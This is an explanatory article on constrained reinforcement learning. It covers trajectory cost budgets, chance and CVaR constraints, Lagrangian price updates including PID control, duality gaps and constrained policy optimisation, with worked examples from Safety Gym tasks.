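# Constrained reinforcement learning with trajectory-level costs, and learning from good and bad trajectories

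## What does it mean to put a budget on a whole trajectory?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, within a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward. The constrained kind suits tasks that combine a goal with a harm to avoid, such as steering a robot across a cluttered room or getting an electric car to a charger before its battery is empty. The limit, called the budget, usually applies to the total cost of one complete run of the task. Researchers call the run a trajectory or an episode, and they call its total cost the trajectory cost. The same agent can produce a low-cost trajectory and then a high-cost one, so "within budget" can mean several different things.

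### A robot among hazards

A common test task comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a public set of simulated environments. A small robot on a flat floor has to drive to a goal circle, and when it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Other circles are hazards, and the version that *Safe CoR* (2024) describes has eight of them. The robot can drive across a hazard, and that is often the quickest way to the goal. The environment rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that the agent can't memorise a route.

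The state is what the robot's sensors report at a given moment: its speed and heading, and the distance and direction of the goal and the hazards. The action is a pair of numbers, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the environment returns two separate numbers. The reward $r_t$ is positive for progress towards the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The cost $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Summed over a trajectory $\tau$, they give the return and the trajectory cost:

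$$R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad C(\tau)=\sum_t c_t .$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. Each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazards on average. Costs can also vary in size. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has binary costs for breaking a speed limit, leaving a permitted region or touching the ground with the wrong limb, but also costs that grow as the agent goes deeper into a hazard or rises further above a set height.

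The discount factor $\gamma$ in the return is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Papers differ on whether to discount the cost too. Ray and colleagues discount neither sum in their evaluation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) discounts only the reward, and *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) discounts both. If the cost is discounted with $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, and even a robot that never leaves a hazard has a total cost below 100. A budget of 25 on the discounted cost is therefore different from a limit of 25 unsafe steps.

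### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Altman's version adds a cost function and a budget $d$ (some papers write $c_{max}$ or $l$). The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

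$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)],$$

among the policies whose expected cost is within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le d.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. A task with several kinds of cost can have a separate budget for each.

The best feasible policy may have to randomise. If one action earns more reward but exceeds the budget, and another stays under the budget but earns little, mixing the two can use up the budget exactly. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions across all states than a policy that never randomises. With a single budget, that policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

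If the cost is simply subtracted from the reward, the designer has to fix the size of the penalty before training. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving remains profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues argue more formally that nobody can work out which penalty will produce a desired level of safety without running the training. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. They add that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further brings no useful benefit, and a budget can specify that point directly in a way a penalty can't. A separate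 cost function may also be easier to reuse, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

A designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well. *ROSARL* (2023) instead puts safety back into the reward, which it replaces with a penalty whenever the agent is in an unsafe state. On the original Safety Gym goal task, this agent explored more safely than two constrained baselines but struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The comparison is a little uneven because the baselines had a budget of 25 and no reason to go below it, while the penalty applied from the first unsafe step.

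### Four readings of "within budget"

Suppose the budget is 25. Policy A has a cost of exactly 20 in every trajectory, while policy B has a cost of 10 in 90% of trajectories and 110 in the other 10%. Jiang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint that could be placed on these policies.

The CMDP constrains the average trajectory cost. Policy B has an expected cost of $0.9\times10+0.1\times110=20$, the same as policy A, so both are feasible and only reward decides between them. Even a robot that sat in a hazard for all 1,000 steps of one trajectory in forty, and avoided hazards in the rest, would be feasible, with an average cost of 25. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises expected cost because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. The paper proposes also measuring the longest unbroken run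 of unsafe steps, which distinguishes twenty separate one-step contacts with a hazard from one stay of twenty steps, even though both have a trajectory cost of 20.

A second reading limits how often the agent overspends. This is a chance constraint:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)>d\big]\le\delta .$$

Policy B breaks the budget in one trajectory in ten, so it passes if the designer accepts $\delta=0.1$ and fails at $\delta=0.05$. The size of the overspend doesn't affect the verdict, which would be the same whether B's bad trajectories cost 26 or 1,000. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider this kind of constraint particularly useful where there is a clear failure state, such as a collision, and one failure is as bad as another.

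Some papers use the same name for a stricter requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives a version that limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. If each unit of cost is a step in a hazard, policies A and B are both certain to enter an unsafe state, so both fail this requirement.

This stricter constraint is hard to solve directly, so researchers often replace it with a constraint on an average. For an episode of $T+1$ states, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe state, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this means that the expected number of unsafe states is at most $\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe state is never larger than that expected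 number, so the chance constraint also holds. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the substitute. With $\delta=0.05$, this happens if a robot enters a hazard in 1% of trajectories and stays for ten steps each time, because its expected number of unsafe states is 0.1.

The third reading looks at the size of the bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average trajectory cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories, and the constraint is $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. The idea comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to limit the losses of a portfolio, and it also goes by the names mean shortfall and tail VaR. Their formula, with $\alpha$ as the worst fraction, is

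$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The number $\nu$ acts as a cut-off. The formula takes the cut-off and adds the average amount by which the worst trajectories exceed it. For policy B at $\alpha=0.1$, a cut-off of 25 gives $25+(0.1\times85)/0.1=110$, and no other cut-off gives less. So B has a CVaR of 110, more than four times the budget, while A has a CVaR of 20.

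The best cut-off is the value at risk, or VaR, which is the cost that all but the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories stay at or below. For B at $\alpha=0.1$, VaR is only 10 even though the worst tenth of trajectories cost 110 each, so it shows little about the tail. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers B's CVaR from 110 to 60, because the worst fifth of its trajectories is half 110s and half 10s. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR in the general case as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. Lumpy distributions like B's are normal in practice, because a hundred runs of a policy give a hundred separate costs, not a smooth curve. Estimating and controlling CVaR from such samples is a separate problem.

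Papers differ in how they use $\alpha$ and the term CVaR. Chow and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so the worst tenth corresponds to $\alpha=0.9$. Jiang and colleagues use CVaR to mean a limit on the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+]\le\beta$. For policy B that excess is 8.5, which looks much milder than 110, though both numbers describe the same behaviour.

Last comes the strictest reading, in which every trajectory must stay within budget:

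$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)\le d\big]=1 .$$

Jiang and colleagues give the example of routing an electric car, where arriving with charge to spare on most days doesn't make up for the battery dying on another. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce reward. The agent also needs to know how much cost it has accumulated, since an action that is fine at a running cost of 5 may break the budget at 24.

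| Reading | Requirement with a budget of 25 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | expected cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| With high probability | at most 5% of trajectories above 25 | 0%, passes | 10%, fails |
| Worst tenth | CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 25 | 20, passes | 110, fails |
| Every trajectory | highest cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 110, fails |

Some of these readings imply others. A policy that keeps every trajectory within budget satisfies the other three. A policy whose CVaR is within budget also has an average within budget, and it overspends in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. Meeting the average and chance constraints does not guarantee a CVaR within budget. At $\delta=0.1$, B meets both but has a CVaR of 110. With a budget of zero, the differences largely disappear, because costs usually cannot be negative and an average of zero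 then means that practically every trajectory costs nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a hard constraint, and a budget above the minimum a soft one.

Policies A and B are made up, but optimisation can produce the same kind of gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If damage is limited to 5 in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes, since $(5/6)^6\approx0.33$.

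Published guarantees need careful reading for the same reason. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy its algorithm tries has an expected cost within budget. That probability refers to the randomness of learning, so the theorem is not a chance constraint, and single trajectories can still exceed the budget. Many other methods promise less during training. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms built on a cumulative budget usually aim to meet it once learning has converged.

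### How an agent learns from returns and costs

Few of these quantities are available exactly, so algorithms estimate them from sampled trajectories. The basic estimate is the value function $V^\pi(s)$, the expected sum of rewards still to come when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$. Their difference is the advantage,

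$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. All three have versions for cost, and a network that learns to estimate the cost still to come is a cost critic. It is an estimate of an average. At the start of a trajectory, a perfect cost critic would output 20 for policy A and 20 for policy B. An imperfect one causes further trouble: Hoang and colleagues blame errors in such estimates for policies that turn out too cautious or too costly.

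A policy gradient method improves the policy by adjusting the weights $\theta$ of its network in the direction that raises the expected return:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In words, the agent tries actions, makes those with a positive advantage more likely and makes the others less likely. The estimates come from the current policy's own trajectories and become unreliable if the policy changes too much at once. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by limiting the change. It compares the new probability of each action with the old one, $w=\pi_{new}(a\mid s)/\pi_{old}(a\mid s)$, and maximises the average of

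$$\min\big(wA,\;\text{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $w$ off at the two bounds and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once an action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain in the objective. PPO on its own ignores cost. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, unconstrained agents of this type earned high returns by taking unsafe actions, and many constrained methods are PPO with some treatment of cost added.

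The occupancy measure describes a policy by where it spends its time. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Expected cost is then the cost of each state-action pair times how often it occurs, added up and rescaled. As Liu and colleagues point out, the CMDP constraint is therefore linear in $\rho^\pi$, though not in the policy. For small problems with known transition probabilities, the CMDP becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

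However, an occupancy measure does not record which visits belonged to the same trajectory. In the left-or-right example, the policy that goes left exactly five times and the policy that goes left with probability 5/6 both average five lefts and one right per episode, so their undiscounted occupancy measures and expected costs are identical. Only the first keeps every episode within the limit. A method that uses only average visits cannot distinguish the two policies, so a chance or CVaR constraint needs information about whole trajectories.

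### A sum of step costs, or one verdict on the whole

Safety Gym reports a cost at every step, and the trajectory cost is the sum of these. Per-step costs help learning a good deal, because the agent can tell which steps had high costs and a cost critic can estimate the remaining cost from any state. But somebody has to write the cost function first, and some judgements can't be divided into per-step costs. A passenger may find a ride too aggressive without being able to say when it became so. Liu and colleagues allow for this with a trajectory cost $c(\tau)$ that can be any function of the whole sequence, for example the output of a neural network that takes the whole trajectory as input.

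In the sparsest case, which Hoang and colleagues consider, an oracle reveals only whether a trajectory of perhaps 1,000 steps violated the constraint. Labels from many trajectories can show that policy A never exceeds the budget and that policy B exceeds it one time in ten. That is enough to check a chance constraint or to detect a violation of the strictest of the four readings. The labels cannot give the expected cost or the CVaR, because a trajectory that cost 26 and one that cost 110 get the same label.

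A label can still serve as a cost. If a violating trajectory counts as 1 and any other as 0, the average label is the probability of a violation, and a budget of 0.05 on that average is exactly the chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$. This cost is difficult to handle because it arrives only at the end and depends on the whole trajectory.

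## How does a price on cost turn the constraint into an ordinary reward problem?

PPO and similar methods maximise a single number, while a CMDP has a return to maximise and a cost to keep within a budget. A very common way to combine the two is to subtract a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, from the return for every unit of cost. During training, the algorithm raises or lowers λ to bring the average trajectory cost to the budget.

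### From a budget to a price

The Lagrangian of the CMDP is the expected return minus λ times the overspend:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The Lagrangian $\mathcal{L}$ can replace the constraint if an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit and push $\mathcal{L}$ towards minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the plain return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy, so the CMDP is the same problem as $\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$.

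The problem becomes easier once the price λ is fixed. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant, so it does not affect which policy is best. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the rest of the objective is the expected discounted sum of $r_t-\lambda c_t$, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any policy reaches at price λ. It is never lower than the return of the best feasible policy, because that policy has no overspend to pay for. Finding the λ with the lowest $D(\lambda)$ is called the dual problem. It is a much smaller search than the original one, since $D$ is convex and there is only one λ per constraint. The slope of $D$ at λ is the budget minus the cost of the best policy at that price, so a step downhill is

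$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]-d)\big),$$

where η is the step size. The price goes up while the agent is over budget and down while it is under.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues combined this update with PPO, and the result, PPO-Lagrangian, is a standard baseline. The open-source library OmniSafe has a version that updates the price before the policy. One round goes roughly as follows:

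1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records the reward and cost of every step. For the two simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes.
2. The algorithm averages the trajectory costs in the batch and updates λ. With a budget of 25, an average cost of 40, a step size of 0.01 and an old price of 0.5, the new price is 0.65.
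3. Using the reward critic and the cost critic, it estimates two advantages for every action in the batch, $A^R$ for reward and $A^C$ for cost.
4. It merges them into one number, $A=(A^R-\lambda A^C)/(1+\lambda)$.
5. PPO makes its usual clipped update with $A$ as the advantage.
6. The algorithm refits both critics to the new data, and the next round begins.

Suppose cutting across a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At the old price of 0.5, the merged advantage is 0.33, so PPO makes the shortcut more likely. At the new price of 0.65, it is only 0.03. If the next batch also has an average cost of 40, the price rises to 0.8, the merged advantage becomes −0.22, and PPO makes the shortcut less likely. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a high price from causing very large policy changes.

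Reward constrained policy optimisation (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses the same price update but only one critic, trained on the reward minus λ times the cost. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) preferred separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change quickly, and each change alters the quantity a single critic has to estimate.

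Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit to 2.6% of that under unconstrained PPO, but it earned only 24% of unconstrained PPO's return.

### When the dual problem has the same answer

Choosing the price before the policy could in principle change the answer. The lowest $D(\lambda)$ might lie above the return of the best feasible policy, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that there is no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result needed proof because expected return is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a gap.

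The proof uses occupancy measures. We can average how often the best policies for budgets of 10 and 30 visit each state-action pair, and some policy has these average visits. Because return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, this policy's expected cost is at most 20 and its return is halfway between the other two. The best return for a budget of 20 is therefore at least that high. The same argument works for any two budgets, so the curve of best return against budget never bends upwards. At any budget above the minimum, a straight line can then touch the curve from above, and its slope is the optimal price λ\*. This price is roughly the extra return from one more unit of budget.

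The theorem covers every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within an error ε, the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that typical policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they may not approximate every policy closely. Their convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best policy at every price.

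One test of the method used a small grid world where the short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When an exact planner found the best route at each price, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per price, it shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. Grouping states together made the policy coarser and widened the gap, and the coarsest policy never learned the task.

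The result also depends on having one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the agent has to prepare for the worst case within a range of probabilities. The duality gap in that example is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

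### The right price may not pick out the right policy

Even with no gap, knowing λ\* may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose an agent can produce only two kinds of trajectory. The safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, the risky one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and the budget is 20. If the agent takes the risk with probability $p$, its expected return is $1+9p$ and its expected cost is $40p$. The budget allows $p$ up to one half, so the best policy takes each option half the time and earns 5.5. (It still exceeds 20 in half of its trajectories.)

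The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}=1+9p-\lambda(40p-20)=1+20\lambda+p\,(9-40\lambda).$$

Everything depends on the sign of $9-40\lambda$, which changes at λ = 9/40, or 0.225.

| Price λ | Best policy at that price | Expected return | Expected cost | $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | always risky | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.225 | any mixture | 1 to 10 | 0 to 40 | 5.5 |
| 0.250 | always safe | 1 | 0 | 6 |

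The lowest value of $D$ is 5.5, which is the return of the best policy, so there is no duality gap. But no fixed price λ singles out the 50:50 policy, because at λ = 0.225 every mixture scores the same, including the one that always takes the risk. The agent always takes the risk if λ is slightly lower and never does if it is slightly higher.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in a simple monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal. Here each region has its own λ, which is a bonus for time spent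 there. If both bonuses are below 1, the best response is to spend half the time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, the best response is to stay in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

They prove that the best constrained policies are always among the policies that are optimal at λ\*, but some of the other policies optimal at λ\* may break the constraint. They expect this problem to be common, because a constrained Markov decision process often needs a randomised policy, whereas an ordinary one always has an optimal policy that never randomises. When randomisation is needed, at least two different policies must be tied at λ\*. If only one policy is optimal at λ\*, the usual method can find it.

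A changing price can satisfy the constraint on average by making the agent alternate between policies. In the safe-or-risky example, suppose λ starts at 0.215 and the step size is 0.001. The agent takes the risk, the cost is 40, and λ rises by 0.02 to 0.235. The agent then plays safe, the cost is 0, and λ falls back to 0.215. This cycle repeats forever, with an average cost of 20 and an average return of 5.5. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a similar result in general. If the agent always uses a policy that is optimal at the current price and the price keeps changing, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest gap between a step's value and its required level. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that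 estimates are unbiased.

However, this guarantee applies to the whole sequence of policies. In the safe-or-risky example, the latest policy when training stops either always costs 40 or always earns 1. Averaging all the policies from training would solve this but requires storing every version of the network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give λ to the policy as an extra input, train it for many different prices, and keep updating the price after training. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The method suits long-running agents, since a single short episode may still fall well outside the limits.

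### Why the price overshoots

In practice λ often swings even when the task doesn't require a mixture, because it accumulates past overspends. Apart from the floor at zero, λ equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of those overspends. Suppose the average cost is falling from 65 towards a budget of 25. Every round on the way down still raises λ, so it peaks just as the cost reaches 25. It is then too high, and the cost keeps falling. λ comes down only while the cost is under budget, and by then the agent is too cautious. λ then drops too far, and the cost climbs back over the budget.

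The policy also takes time to respond to changes in λ. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the two together on the monitoring task, λ passed the switching point after about 382,000 runs and kept rising, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that training may then produce many over-budget policies before λ takes full effect.

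The swings have a mathematical description that goes back to work by Platt and Barr in 1988. For the simpler problem of minimising $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)=0$, gradient steps on $x$ and λ together behave like

$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\nabla g(x)=0,$$

which resembles the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls $x$ back towards the constraint, and α is the learning rate of λ. The matrix $A$ depends on the curvature of $f$ and $g$ and acts as friction. With too little friction, the system overshoots and swings back.

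Stooke and colleagues recognised the usual λ update as integral control, a method engineers use to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set level. They replaced it with PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. If $C_k$ is the average trajectory cost in round $k$, the new price is

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P(C_k-d)+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\,C_k-C_{k-1})\big),$$

with $I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+C_k-d)$. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term, and setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method.

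The proportional term responds to the current overspend and adds friction to the spring equation. As the cost falls from 65 to 26, this term falls from $40K_P$ to $K_P$, so the total price can start to drop before the cost falls below the budget. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise the price before the agent goes over budget. It has no effect when the cost falls. The integral term is still necessary because without it a small overspend could persist indefinitely.

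Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot with the ordinary update in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, they set $K_I=0.01$ and tested budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ damped the oscillations at all four budgets. On a harder task with a budget of 50, proportional control removed most of the oscillation for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1, so the usable range was about a thousandfold. Across four environments, with four runs per setting, proportional control also reduced the total cost above the budget during training whenever $K_I$ was below 0.1.

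A much larger $K_I$ can also remove the oscillations, but at $K_I=0.1$ on the button task, λ jumped between extremes from one round to the next and the agent earned less reward. With proportional control and $K_I=0.001$, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent could keep learning from reward in every round. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the same task.

PID control still needs suitable constants, and these depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right price ten times higher. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. On a simple navigation task, learning then looked almost the same when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances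 to the cost and compensates for them. It treats both the ordinary and the PID update as special cases, and its tests so far are all in simulation.

### How sensitive the results are

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* guide warns that a high starting price or learning rate may lead to low reward, and low values to violations. Good values also vary a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed prices from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the highest price up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its return at a price of zero. That price was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in a car navigation task and a running task, and 30 in two others.

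Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed study of the question in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO at 25 fixed prices between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They compared the best fixed price for each budget with the ordinary gradient update and a PID update, using ten runs of 35 million steps each. The study took 2,480 training runs in total. The table shows return / cost for the four navigation tasks, with costs above the budget in bold.

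| Task | Budget | Best fixed price | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / **27.5** |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / **11.4** | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / **15.6** |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / **11.9** | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / **10.7** |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / **25.5** | 22.8 / **25.5** | 24.7 / **30.8** |
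| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / **26.7** | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / **28.1** | 4.4 / **25.4** | 5.5 / 20.4 |

At a budget of 10, the gradient update stayed within budget on all four tasks, while PID did so on only one. At a budget of 25, PID stayed within budget on three tasks and the gradient update on one. But on the three tasks where the gradient update exceeded the budget of 25, it did so by at most 1.7, and each excess was smaller than the spread between runs.

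The poor PID results at the tighter budget are weak evidence against well-tuned PID control. Spoor and colleagues set both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used a $K_P$ of 0.25 or 1. Unless the software rescales costs, a cost 15 over budget adds only 0.0015 to the price through the proportional term. The prices in the sweep ranged from 0.1 to 10, so this version of PID was probably close to a slow integral update.

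The study also found that the same change in budget can greatly affect the return in one task and barely affect it in another. On Goal, moving from a budget of 10 to 25 raised the return at the best fixed price from 5.8 to 23.8, about one unit of return for each extra unit of cost. On Circle, the same move raised it only from 43.4 to 45.2. Spoor and colleagues recommend using a set of budgets for each task, because an algorithm that does well at one budget may do badly at another.

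## How is the budget turned into a limit on each policy update or each step?

A penalty on cost corrects a policy only after it has exceeded the budget. PPO-Lagrangian may go through many over-budget policies before the penalty weight λ settles, which is a problem if a real robot has to run each of them to collect data. Other methods keep the budget as a constraint and apply it to every policy update, or to the action in every state. A new policy's cost is unknown until the agent has tried it, so these methods have to estimate it from data collected with an earlier policy.

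### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, the best-known method of this kind. It starts from an exact formula for the cost of a new policy π′ in terms of the old policy π. If $J_C$ is the expected discounted trajectory cost and $A^C$ is the old policy's cost advantage, then

$$J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^C(s,a)\big].$$

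The new cost is the old cost plus the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The average runs over the states that the new policy visits, and there is no data on those yet. CPO uses the states that the old policy visited instead:

$$\hat{J}_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^C(s,a)\big].$$

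Suppose the old policy has a cost of 22 and the budget is 25. If the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.02, the estimate is 24 and the update is acceptable. At 0.04 the estimate is 26, which is too high.

The estimate goes wrong when the new policy visits states at different rates than the old one. Suppose the new policy has a cost advantage of 1 in a narrow gap between two hazards and 0 everywhere else. The old policy spent 1% of its time in the gap, so the estimated cost is 22 + 100 × 0.01 = 23. If the new policy spends 5% of its time there, the true cost is 27.

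CPO therefore limits how far the policy can move in one update. It measures the change by the KL divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. The problem it solves at each update is

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{J}_C(\pi')\le d,\quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta,$$

where $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average divergence over the old policy's states. The policies within δ of the old one form the trust region. At δ = 0.01, the probability of any given action can change by at most about 7 percentage points, averaged over states.

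Solving this exactly for a network with thousands of weights would take too long. CPO treats the return and the estimated cost as straight-line functions of the weights θ, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. When the problem has a solution, the update is

$$\theta_{new}=\theta+\frac{1}{\kappa}H^{-1}(g-\lambda b).$$

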